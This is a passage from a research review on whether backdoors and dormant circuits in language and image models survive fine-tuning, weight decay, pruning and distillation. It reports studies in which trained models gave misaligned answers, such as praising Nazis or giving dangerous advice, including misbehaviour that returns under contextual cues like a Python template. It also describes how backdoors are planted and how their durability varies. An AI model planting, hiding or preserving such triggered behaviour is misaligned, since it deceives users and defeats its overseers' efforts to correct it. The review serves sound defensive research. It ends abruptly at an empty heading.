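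Erasure did not seem to depend on overwriting the same individual weights. In eight sequences, Huang and colleagues listed the 1,000 weights that changed most while the model learned each of the two backdoors. No more than 4 weights appeared on both lists, whether or not the original behaviour survived. The lists of neurons whose activity changed most overlapped by 23 to 79 per cent. This is consistent with interference through shared signals, as in the three-weight model, although eight sequences are too few to link the overlap to any particular outcome.

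Backdoors were more likely to survive when a model learned two to four of them together. Training in a new backdoor erased 28 of 78 such backdoors (36 per cent). However, when one backdoor in a group was targeted by pairing its trigger with harmless replies, the others usually weakened too, and the attack success rate fell below 5 per cent for 52 of these 60 other backdoors. A mechanism shared within each group could explain both results, since examples of every backdoor in the group would have strengthened it and damage to it would affect them all.

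### Recognition without action

The second half of the defence trained the model not to act on the new trigger. In one version, the training examples showed the model ignoring the new trigger and completing the user's task. The ASR of the original backdoor then fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs, although no example had mentioned its trigger. In the other version, the examples showed the model naming the new trigger and refusing to act on it. The ASR of the original backdoor then fell below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs.

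Training with refusals also left the models able to recognise the new trigger. All three models measured still announced it every time but no longer performed the action. So recognition can continue without the action, although these models had been trained on examples of that combination. The 11 rerouted cases in which neither action reliably followed are stronger evidence, because nothing had taught the model to recognise the original trigger and then respond as usual.

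Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model that had stopped announcing the trigger still recognized it internally. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state is promoting. After the whole procedure, the model answered the original trigger normally, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers.

This is weak evidence that the model still recognised the trigger, because the same method found such words prominent in the original backdoored model even when the input contained no trigger. Their presence shows that the backdoor's vocabulary was still easy to detect, but not that the model could still tell triggered inputs from normal ones. A better test would compare the lens's results for triggered and normal inputs after the procedure.

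If a trigger detector does survive, it matters in practice how easily a new action could attach to it. Relearning speed would help to show this, as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiments on counting. An attack success rate of zero doesn't show whether the model has lost the detector or only the step that turns detection into action.

### Misbehaviour that returns in a familiar context

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Models trained to write insecure code without warning the user have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. The misbehaviour may come to depend on a trigger even though nobody plants one in these experiments.

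Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They asked it eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. After training on all 10,000 examples, the model almost never gave misaligned answers. But when it was instructed to write its answer inside a Python template, which resembled the insecure-code data, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. GPT-4o without this training gave no misaligned answers.

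The ratio is large, but it rests on few misaligned answers. Eight questions with 100 answers each, over three training runs, make 2,400 answers, so the comparison is between roughly ten misaligned answers and one. However, Dubiński and colleagues found similar results with a different set of benign examples and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The effect was much larger when the insecure code and the good examples were mixed in a single round of training. Under the Python instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time with 20 per cent insecure code and 25.0 per cent of the time with 90 per cent. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent in both cases. In a mixture, the bad examples keep reinforcing the behaviour in their own context while the good examples suppress it elsewhere, so the easiest way to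 fit the data may be to learn to behave badly only in that context. When the good examples come afterwards, nothing maintains the bad behaviour in either context, which may be why it fell so low even under the Python instruction.

The context can also be a topic rather than a format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

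*An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) gives reason for caution about all such results. In it, Rao, Gong and colleagues repeatedly trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. Emergent misalignment seemed easy to cure at first, because about 40 examples of sound advice removed most of it and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

They then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Much of what had looked like a lasting change of character was apparently a response to answer length. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, but they found that the two did not consistently occur together. They tested only one model, trained only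 through LoRA adapters.

The two studies can be reconciled. Rao and colleagues asked only ordinary questions, so they would have missed misbehaviour that needed a special context. Dubiński and colleagues used good examples that differed from the bad ones in format as well as content, the same kind of difference that made the early experiments on financial advice misleading. Both sets of results suggest that models tie behaviour to superficial features of the data from which they learned it. A model may therefore seem to have lost a behaviour because the test questions lack those features, or seem to resist retraining because the good examples lack them.

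For the same reason, "persistence" may be too strong a word for a rate of 0.41 per cent. Some effect of the earlier training remained, since GPT-4o without that training never gave such answers to these questions. Neither study traced the circuits involved or measured how quickly the behaviour could return under the Python instruction, so it is unknown whether the effect came from an intact circuit that rarely activates or a faint remnant of one.

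### The objection from artificial implantation

One objection to the backdoor experiments is that researchers planted the behaviours on purpose. They trained the model on hundreds or thousands of direct examples, often until the behaviour appeared every time. A behaviour that arises as a by-product of ordinary training would rarely be so strong, and strength was one of the properties associated with survival in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. Planting a behaviour can also distort the rest of the model. Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of software problems before they planted the backdoor and 6.7 per cent afterwards.

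How a backdoor is planted affects how well it survives later training. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that still had ASRs of 54 to 77 per cent after a second round of training, and planted them again using examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the second round of training erased four of the five. Souly and colleagues found that the rate of decline varied with the poisoning schedule, and Hu and colleagues found a very large difference between prose and dialogues. If durability varies this much among planted behaviours, no percentage from these studies can be used to estimate the durability of unplanted ones.

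The explanation for why planted backdoors persist or disappear also applies to circuits that form by accident, because gradient descent does not distinguish between connections by their origin. Dormancy can protect both kinds of circuit, and changes to components they share with other circuits can disrupt them. Experiments with planted backdoors can show that these processes occur in large models and are strong enough to matter, but not how often ordinary training produces a circuit that stays dormant for long.

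Conditional misalignment is closer to the natural case, because Dubiński and colleagues chose the bad examples but did not design fishing or Python templates as triggers. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found context-dependent misalignment in a model after it had received RL from human feedback, and Murray and colleagues (2026), who attributed unintended behaviours in leading models to uneven formatting and style in their training data. Gupta and colleagues traced another example, hint-following, to ordinary pretraining. It also depends on a cue in the prompt, and it generally grew stronger during RL.

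Hint-following also shows that planted backdoors could understate how well natural behaviours persist. A backdoor contributes nothing to the tasks the model later trains on, so training on those tasks tends not to repair any damage to it. A natural behaviour may share components with something useful, such as paying attention to what the user believes, and training will tend to maintain those components. But shared components are also active on the new data, so training can change them. Which effect is larger probably depends on the behaviour.

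These experiments also leave open whether a part of a network that pursues goals would survive later training. Hu and colleagues point out that their backdoor produces one fixed command, and that nobody knows whether behaviour that adapts to its circumstances would last as well. A fixed response needs little more than a trigger detector and a link to a memorised string. A part that planned its actions would depend on many more of the network's abilities, and training could disrupt it by changing any of them.

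## How fast weight decay erases what is not used

A dormant circuit receives no gradient from data that never activate it, but weight decay shrinks its weights anyway. If decay worked quickly, a backdoor whose trigger never appeared again would soon fade, as would any other unused structure. The speed depends on the learning rate η and the decay strength λ.

### The half-life of an unused weight

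Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. With m and s again standing for the running averages of a weight's gradient and squared gradient, the update is

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η m / (√s + ε)

If a weight stops receiving a gradient, m soon falls to almost nothing and only the first term matters. After t updates the weight has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of its size, which is very close to e^(−ηλt). It has halved when ηλt equals ln 2, so

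half-life = ln 2 / (ηλ) ≈ 0.693 / (ηλ)

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default among pretraining runs whose settings are known. Learning rates vary more, and fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than pretraining. The table shows results for one plausible pretraining rate and two plausible fine-tuning rates, all with λ = 0.1.

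| Learning rate | Half-life in updates | Weight left after 3,000 updates | Weight left after 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 23,000 | 91.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.0001 | 69,000 | 97.0% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 693,000 | 99.7% | 90.5% |

Decay therefore does very little during ordinary fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues' coding agents lost most of their backdoor behaviour in 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning. At rates like these, the main cause must have been the gradient's effect on shared weights. The figures also fit the Korean experiments of Han, Song and Park, in which turning off weight decay made no clear difference to forgetting. With LoRA, decay shrinks only the added matrices and does not change the old circuit's weights.

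### Signals that pass through several layers

A circuit usually fades faster than its individual weights. If a signal passes through k layers of unused weights, each layer multiplies it by a factor that is shrinking as e^(−ηλt), so the signal as a whole shrinks as

e^(−kηλt)

and its half-life is k times shorter. A signal that enters a neuron, leaves it and is then copied by an attention head passes through four sets of weights: those into and out of the neuron, and the head's value and output weights. At the pretraining rate in the table, it would halve in about 5,800 updates. The head also needs its query and key weights to find the right position. As these shrink, its attention spreads more evenly over the text, so the circuit may fail sooner than the four-layer calculation suggests.

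*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the two-layer case exactly. In this model, when a neuron is inactive on every training input, its amplitude (the product of its incoming and outgoing weights) falls at twice the rate of either. Its direction stays fixed, so the neuron still responds to the same inputs, only more weakly. Decay alone therefore preserves the form of an unused mechanism while its weights remain large enough to matter, and multiplying them by a constant would restore it. In practice, other updates also disturb the weights, so the restoration would be less exact.

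Normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, complicate the calculation. If every weight before such a layer shrank by the same factor, the rescaling would cancel the change. But an unused circuit's signal is usually only a small part of what the layer rescales, so it still fades relative to the signals from circuits in use.

Behaviour can also persist after much of the signal has decayed. Suppose a circuit raises the score of the right token 5 points above that of the only other likely token, which gives the right token a probability of 99 per cent. The probability is still 92 per cent when the signal has halved, and 78 per cent when it has fallen to a quarter. An evaluator who recorded only the most likely token would see no change.

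### Weights as a moving average of past updates

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, show that the same update can be read as a moving average. Write α for ηλ and x for the gradient part of the update divided by α, that is, x = −m / (λ(√s + ε)). Then

θ ← (1 − α)θ + αx

Each training step shrinks the old weight slightly and adds a small update. An update made n steps ago therefore counts e^(−ηλn) times as much as the latest one, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), is the number of updates after which this factor falls to 37 per cent. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, it is about 33,000 updates.

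A useful circuit's weights may look constant throughout training, but at each update decay shrinks them by 0.003 per cent and the gradient restores the same amount. After ten timescales, less than 0.005 per cent of each weight comes directly from updates made before that period. Under AdamW, a weight pattern therefore persists only if the gradient keeps renewing it, unless the learning rate is so low or the run so short that decay has little effect.

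The moving average treats the updates as given, although each one depends on the weights at the time, as Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) note in *Power Lines*. An early circuit can shape the later updates that renew it. It may then strongly influence the final network even though hardly any of the final weight comes from updates made when it formed.

### What is left at the end of pretraining

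The learning rate usually rises briefly at the start of pretraining and then falls, so the timescale changes during the run. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, show that the starting weights' share after t updates is approximately

(1 − ᾱ)^(t−1)

where ᾱ is the average of ηλ over the run. For example, a run of a million updates with an average learning rate of 0.00005 and a λ of 0.1 leaves about 0.7 per cent of the starting weights.

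The best timescale depends on how much text the model sees. For *Power Lines*, Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 language models and looked for the timescale that gave the lowest loss. It was about the length of the whole run at one training token per parameter, and about 1% of the run at 1,000 tokens per parameter. Their fitted law, in which the best share of the run is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, gives a value closer to 3% at 1,000.

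These timescales are calculated at the peak learning rate, which is twice the average rate in their schedule. Combining the law with the formula for the starting weights gives a rough estimate of what remains under well-tuned decay. At 20 tokens per parameter, about a tenth of the starting weights would remain, and a weight that stopped receiving a gradient halfway through the run would keep about half its size. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, less than a millionth of the starting weights would remain, and such a weight would keep about 1 per cent of its size. Developers often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-7B, for example, was trained on about 350.

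Tests on training data suggest that models lose much of what was specific to early training. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) evaluated finished models on their own training batches in the original order. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen, and better on batches from a later part of training. In models from 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, the decay timescale largely determined when in training those better-remembered batches occurred.

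However, the moving average alone did not predict these curves because it gave too much weight to early updates, so the researchers added a factor that reduced their importance further. They attribute the need for this factor to drift. As the rest of the network changes, an old update may no longer help with the text that produced it, even if it is still present in the weights.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also found that models forget faster than decay alone would predict. They inserted test questions into the training data and measured how much better a model did on these than on similar questions it had not seen. In a model with 124 million parameters, the advantage disappeared after about 12 billion further tokens, even for questions that had appeared 144 times. For OLMo-7B, four appearances raised accuracy by 17 percentage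 points on average, and another 25,000 updates removed 87 per cent of the gain. At the pretraining settings in the table, decay alone would leave 47 per cent of a weight after that many updates.

Decay thus sets an upper limit on how much of an old example remains, and training on other text usually removes it sooner. Using this limit, Bordt and colleagues infer that OLMo-7B and Llama 3 405B have forgotten the data from the start of their training. For Llama, they had to assume that the weight decay coefficient λ was 0.1.

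A model can forget training examples without losing the circuits it learned from them. For example, a model that no longer remembers its first million documents still has the grammar it began to learn from them, because every later document used the same grammar. The studies measure the loss of details that later text did not repeat, so they are better evidence about unused structure than about early learning in general.

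### How much use is enough

Many circuits are useful only occasionally, so the gradient strengthens their weights from time to time, while decay shrinks them at every update. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Grokking Can Be Steered* that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large relative to the part of its update that does not come from the gradient, such as weight decay.

They trained a small network on addition modulo 31, in which 20 + 15 gives 4. It had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned from 60 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. On this task, accuracy on the remaining pairs rises only long after the network has fitted its training examples, a delay called grokking. To count the neurons that took part in the first hidden layer, the researchers measured the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed

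effective neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

The effective number of neurons is 100 if 100 neurons have outgoing weights of equal size and the others have none. With standard training it was about 154 of 256, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average size. When the researchers rescaled the gradients of the incoming weights so that every neuron's gradient had the same size but kept its direction, the effective number rose to 254. The network still used the same method, which represents numbers as angles and adds them, and its accuracy on the held-out pairs fell only from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

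Rescaling a gradient also changes its size relative to the decay, so Sager and colleagues tested the two effects separately. When they adjusted only the decay on each neuron, the effective number was again 254. When they rescaled the gradient and the decay together, keeping their ratio the same, it was 147. The ratio therefore determined how many neurons lasted, not the size of the gradient by itself.

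Nearly all 256 neurons took part when the network first fitted its training examples. The number then fell during the delay before accuracy on the held-out pairs rose. A likely reason is that fitting the examples makes the gradients small, so weight decay becomes relatively stronger.

### Where the decay enters the update

The main experiments used an older form of the rule, coupled weight decay, which adds λθ to the gradient before Adam processes it. Adam divides its input by the input's typical size. For a weight whose own gradient is close to zero, λθ makes up almost the whole input, and Adam turns it into a step of nearly η, the learning rate. With η and λ both 0.001, as in these experiments, a weight of 0.1 with no gradient would lose most of its size in a few hundred updates, once earlier gradients had dropped out of Adam's averages. AdamW uses decoupled decay, which bypasses this division,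 so at the same settings a weight with no gradient takes 693,000 updates to halve.

Under AdamW, a weight holds its size when the gradient step equals the decay:

|m| / (√s + ε) = λ|θ|

With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.02 can withstand decay even if its average gradient is 0.002 times the size of its typical gradient, as long as the average keeps pushing against the decay.

Rare use may therefore be enough to maintain a weight. With the averaging constants in *Power Lines* (0.9 for m and 0.95 for s), one isolated gradient moves a weight by about 6η in total over the following updates, even if the gradient is small, as long as it is well above ε. Decay removes 0.002η per update from a weight of 0.02, so one such gradient about every 3,000 updates would balance it. This is a best case, because a weight that is also used for other tasks receives other gradients, which increase s and reduce how far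 each gradient moves the weight.

The experiments with AdamW agree with this analysis. On modular addition, the equivalent of about 233 of the 256 neurons stayed in use, even with a λ of 1, which the network needed to generalise in the time available. Sager and colleagues also trained a language model with 30 million parameters on children's stories. With coupled decay, 24 per cent of the units in its feed-forward layers became nearly unused. Adjusting each unit's decay to match its gradient reduced this to 1.3 per cent, and using AdamW reduced it to 0.9 per cent.

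The last figure may partly reflect the length of the run. If the AdamW models had the same learning-rate schedule as the others, their average learning rate was about 0.001. With the λ of 0.1 used for AdamW, a weight with no gradient would then shrink to about 9 per cent of its size over 24,000 updates. A unit that lost its gradient partway through would still have been above the one-tenth threshold at the end, so a longer run might have left more units nearly unused.

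AdamW also gives less protection when gradients become extremely small. In a transformer trained for a long time on modular addition, the gradients fell far below ε, and Adam stopped scaling them up to full-sized steps. The equivalent of only 61 per cent of the transformer's 4,096 feed-forward neurons stayed in use. The share was 82 per cent when the researchers applied decay to the weight matrices but not to the normalization layers, as most current code does.

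### Does losing old structure make a model more adaptable?

Neurons that weight decay has left nearly unused can become useful again when the task changes. Sager and colleagues trained their addition networks on subtraction, which uses the same representation of numbers. The standard network, which had many unused neurons, needed 640 passes through the data to reach 90 per cent accuracy. The network with nearly all its neurons in use needed 1,540, and a network trained from scratch needed 1,410. In another test, removing the nearly unused neurons beforehand increased the standard network's training from 652 to 1,204 passes. On multiplication, which needs a different representation, both pretrained networks were slower than one trained from scratch.

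Han, Bordt and colleagues found that language models pretrained with stronger weight decay can perform better after fine-tuning. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of the weight decay coefficient λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the best λ was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for those pretrained on 140, both well above the usual 0.1.

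At 140 tokens per parameter, the models pretrained with stronger weight decay (λ = 0.3 and 1.0) performed better after fine-tuning than the model with λ = 0.1, even though their pretrained loss on unseen text was higher (2.621 and 2.706, compared with 2.609).

Faster loss of old structure is a plausible explanation, since raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the half-life of an unused weight to a tenth. Two of the researchers' measurements are consistent with this. Models trained with stronger decay had a smaller gap between their loss on the training text and on unseen text, so they had retained less that was specific to the training text. A λ of 1.0 also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine where attention goes, so attention depended on fewer independent directions.

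A third measurement fits this explanation less well. Linear probes read the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately from the models with stronger decay, and models with higher probe accuracy tended to do better after fine-tuning. The models with stronger decay had more accessible general features as well as more empty space. Fine-tuning may have gone better because it could reuse those features, as in many of the experiments on existing circuits.

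Strong decay may also help because it leaves smaller weights, which the same fine-tuning step changes by a larger fraction. If that were the whole explanation, a higher fine-tuning learning rate should give the other models the same advantage. But when Han, Bordt and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay during fine-tuning, the models pretrained with stronger decay still did better.

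None of these measurements tracks a particular circuit as it falls out of use. A more direct test would train a known circuit into several models early in pretraining, then remove the data on which it is used and vary λ across the models. This explanation would be much stronger if the models in which the circuit faded most also adapted best, and if removing the circuit by other means gave the same benefit.

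### A masked circuit and its mask

Weight decay can remove an old capability that fine-tuning has only hidden. In the earlier two-weight example, training on the input (1, 0.5) ended at u = −0.4 and v = 0.8, where the mask u cancelled the old path through v and neither weight changed further.

Weight decay shrinks both weights by the same factor. When they have halved to −0.2 and 0.4, the output is still −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. The loss never rises, so no gradient opposes the decay, and the old path and its mask disappear together. Resetting u to zero before any decay would restore an output of 0.4 on this input, but the same reset would restore only 0.2 after one half-life and 0.1 after two.

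If the new target is 0.1 instead of 0, training without decay ends at u = −0.32 and v = 0.84. Decay that is weak compared with the gradient then moves the weights slowly towards u = 0.08 and v = 0.04, the smallest pair that gives the required output. This removes almost all of the old path, and v keeps a small value only because it contributes to the output on the new data. Sager and colleagues describe the same process in their networks, where decay removes weight along directions that don't affect the outputs on the training examples once those examples fit.

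In a deep network, the mask and the circuit it masks may fade at different speeds. If the old circuit passes through four layers and the mask through one, the circuit weakens faster and the mask begins to overcorrect. This causes errors on the training data, and the gradient then reduces the mask to match the weakened circuit. The old answer may never reappear on those data.

At fine-tuning learning rates, though, this process is too slow to matter in most runs. A wrapper and the capability it masks would both keep more than 98 per cent of their strength through 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, even if each passed through five layers. Decay is much more likely to remove a masked capability if pretraining continues for tens of thousands of updates at a high learning rate.

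### Why decay spares useful circuits

Weight decay does not remove a circuit that the training data keep in use, provided that the gradient can offset the decay. But if another circuit produces the same outputs with smaller weights, decay may favour it, and training can gradually replace the first circuit with the second. Sager and colleagues cite Varma and colleagues (2023), who explain grokking in this way: a circuit for the general rule gradually displaces memorised answers because it achieves more with the same amount of weight. Such a replacement requires a circuit with smaller weights that training can reach by small steps, and it concerns only how the model produces its outputs on the training data.

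Training maintains the weights that its data use, whatever those weights do on other inputs. In the three-weight model of a backdoor, y = w(u·x1 + v·x2), ordinary data use u and w, so the gradient maintains both and only the trigger's weight v decays. A triggered response that passed through four layers would have a half-life of about 5,800 updates at the pretraining rate if all four decayed. If ordinary tasks used three of those layers, so that only the fourth decayed, the half-life would be 23,000 updates.

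If ordinary tasks used all four layers, decay would not weaken the response. Decay might also fail to weaken the attention heads behind hint-following. If those heads also help a model use correct information from its prompt, training on ordinary text will maintain them, and the model will still be able to follow a wrong hint.

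## What pruning and distillation remove

Unlike weight decay, pruning deletes weights or whole units, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones the network can do without. In distillation, developers train a new network on the old one's outputs. Distillation and most kinds of pruning rely on a sample of inputs, and a dormant circuit may be inactive on all of them.

### How pruning chooses what to delete

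The simplest pruning rule deletes the smallest weights and needs no data. Another runs the network on sample inputs and deletes the least active units. *Lethe* (2025) describes Wanda, a method for pruning language models that combines the two by deleting the weights with the lowest product of size and input activation.

A third approach estimates how much the loss would rise without each weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived an estimate for networks that have finished training, when the slope of the loss is close to zero and curvature matters most. Deleting a weight u moves it by −u, which raises the loss by about

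s = ½hu²

where h is the curvature of the loss along that weight. They call s the weight's saliency. The formula ignores interactions between weights, and it assumes that the curvature stays the same as the weight moves to zero. Size and saliency can disagree:

- a weight of 2 with curvature 0.01 has a saliency of ½ × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02
- a weight of 0.1 with curvature 10 has a saliency of ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05

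Pruning by size would delete the second weight, although losing it costs two and a half times as much.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 2,578 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Deleting parameters by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them by size. The predicted rise matched the actual one for about the first 800 deletions and was too low after that, partly because the formula ignores interactions between parameters. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as the original after losing 1,500 parameters.

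### Why a dormant circuit looks expendable

The curvature for a connection is proportional to the square of the signal entering it, averaged over the data. If that signal is zero on every input, the saliency is zero, no matter how large the weight is.

In the three-weight model of a backdoor, y = w(u·x1 + v·x2), suppose all the weights are 1 and the pruning data contain only the ordinary input (1, 0) with target 1. Under squared loss, u and w each have a saliency of 1, and v has a saliency of 0. Pruning by saliency or by activity therefore deletes v, which reduces the response to the trigger alone from 1 to 0 and leaves the ordinary output unchanged. Pruning by size cannot distinguish the three weights, so it may leave a dormant circuit intact until weight decay has made its weights small.

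Gao and colleagues trained sparse models using a form of size-based pruning. After each update, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. A circuit's weights survive this pruning only if they stay among the largest in their matrix. Pruning should therefore remove a dormant circuit as soon as weight decay shrinks its weights below the cut-off, long before decay alone would have erased them.

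These examples apply only if the dormant behaviour has its own weights or units. If it depends instead on how strongly a shared unit fires, the unit will look useful on ordinary data, and pruning will keep it.

### Fine-pruning of backdoored networks

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested activity-based pruning on three backdoored networks: a face recognition network triggered by sunglasses, a spoken digit network triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic sign network triggered by a sticky note. They ran each network on clean inputs and deleted neurons from its last convolutional layer, starting with the least active.

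The first deletions had no effect, because those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Once pruning had removed 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its original level. Further deletions reduced that accuracy. When pruning stopped at an accuracy loss of about 4 per cent, the ASR had fallen from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 per cent for speech and from 98 to 35 per cent for traffic signs.

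Liu and colleagues then trained versions in which the backdoor and the ordinary task used the same neurons, and pruning could no longer remove the backdoor without badly damaging accuracy. In the face network, accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23 per cent before the backdoor failed. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13 per cent lowered accuracy by 55 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the earlier version.

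Their remedy, fine-pruning, prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. The table gives the ASR after each treatment.

| Network | Neurons the backdoor uses | No treatment | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly its own | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Mostly its own | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
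| Traffic signs | Mostly its own | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning cannot change neurons that stay inactive on clean data, but can change shared ones. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation. The face and speech results do not fit it well, because fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor that had its own neurons, and it worked slightly less well on the shared speech backdoor than on the separate one. Fine-tuning may have changed other weights that the face backdoor depended on, as in the three-weight model.

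Fine-pruning has a mixed record on newer image classifiers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four conventional backdoors, each with an initial attack success rate (ASR) of at least 97 per cent. It removed two completely, reduced one to 48.5 per cent and left one at 99.5 per cent. Fine-tuning alone had brought the first two below 1 per cent. Pruning made a clear difference only to the third, whose ASR was 92.3 per cent after fine-tuning alone.

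### Pruning language models

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, removed attention heads from backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model, and then fine-tuned them on clean film reviews. The backdoors made BERT judge negative reviews as positive when they had a certain sentence structure or writing style. With fine-tuning alone, the model misjudged 41.7 per cent of negative reviews with the structural trigger and 35.4 per cent with the stylistic one. The best pruning method for each trigger lowered these figures to 31.7 and 28.1 per cent. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning gave 33.4 and 28.2 per cent, so pruning may have contributed little.

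How well pruning removes a backdoor also depends on the behaviour it triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares how quickly pruned language models lose a backdoor with how quickly they lose general ability, measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When pruning removed whole components, a backdoor that suppressed refusals weakened faster than general ability. Deleting individual weights throughout the model cut that backdoor's attack success rate to about 2 per cent, but the MMLU score fell to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers persisted, and in some cases grew stronger as the model deteriorated. *ToxScreen* attributes this to the backdoor being spread across the network at least as widely as general ability.

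*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives a similar explanation for spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Pruning the units that fired least on clean data left the ASR unchanged in three cases and never lowered it by more than 28 percentage points, apparently because the backdoor used neurons that also did normal work. Pruning can even bring out behaviour that the full model does not show. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) found this in language models, and Jain and colleagues found it when they deleted a wrapper's neurons.

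### Lottery tickets

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket experiments, published in 2019, are the best known on subnetworks that remain after pruning. They trained small image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again. Subnetworks with at most a fifth of the original weights could match the full network's accuracy. The same subnetworks did worse when retrained from new random starting values.

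A small set of connections with suitable starting values can therefore be enough to learn a task. But Frankle and Carbin chose which connections to protect from deletion, and retraining then changed the weights of those connections, so the experiments do not show a subnetwork keeping itself in place. They also provide no evidence about goals, because Frankle and Carbin selected connections by weight size after training on image classification and did not test whether any connection represented an objective.

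### Distillation as a filter

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an old one, the teacher, on a set of transfer inputs. Developers usually do this to get a smaller, cheaper model. Distillation copies no weights from the trained teacher, so the student can have one of the teacher's mechanisms only if it learns that mechanism itself or already has it.

Suppose a student version of the three-weight model is trained only on the teacher's outputs for (1, 0). The student's v gets no gradient and keeps its starting value, whatever the teacher's v was. The student therefore does not learn the teacher's response to the trigger, which never appears in the transfer data.

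Lee, Kim and colleagues distilled backdoored image classifiers into smaller student models using ordinary images. The four conventional backdoors had attack success rates of 96 to 100 per cent in the teachers and below 1 per cent in the students. When the backdoor relied on a feature that already occurs in ordinary images, the students' attack success rate was 95 to 99 per cent.

To explain the difference, the researchers found the eight channels (groups of units that respond to the same feature across an image) that contributed most to each backdoor's target answer. They ranked them against the network's other channels by their contribution on 20,000 ordinary images. The channels for conventional backdoors were between the 1st and 22nd percentiles. Those for the natural features were between the 52nd and 56th in the teachers, so they contributed about as much as a typical channel on ordinary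 images. When the researchers counted only the top four channels, one natural feature was much closer to the conventional backdoors, at the 28th percentile, while the highest of those was at the 21st.

The backdoors based on natural features also did not pass to the student when the transfer images left out the target class. This is weaker evidence that distillation removes backdoors, because a student trained without images of a class is unlikely to predict that class anyway.

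### Latent capabilities in a new network

A latent capability does not show in behaviour, so a student that starts from random weights should not acquire it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with a model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained this model and a randomly initialised network to match the outputs of a third model, which had never been trained on Korean. Both came to imitate the third model almost perfectly. The researchers then trained all three on Korean for 500 updates. The model originally trained on both languages learned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

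In a further test, the researchers suppressed Korean with standard methods for removing unwanted knowledge, then distilled the resulting models into new networks. The new networks relearned Korean far more slowly than the models they were distilled from. The researchers also tried damaging the old weights with random noise before distillation instead of replacing them completely. More damage made relearning slower, but the model then took more training to repair.

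### What a language model's outputs reveal

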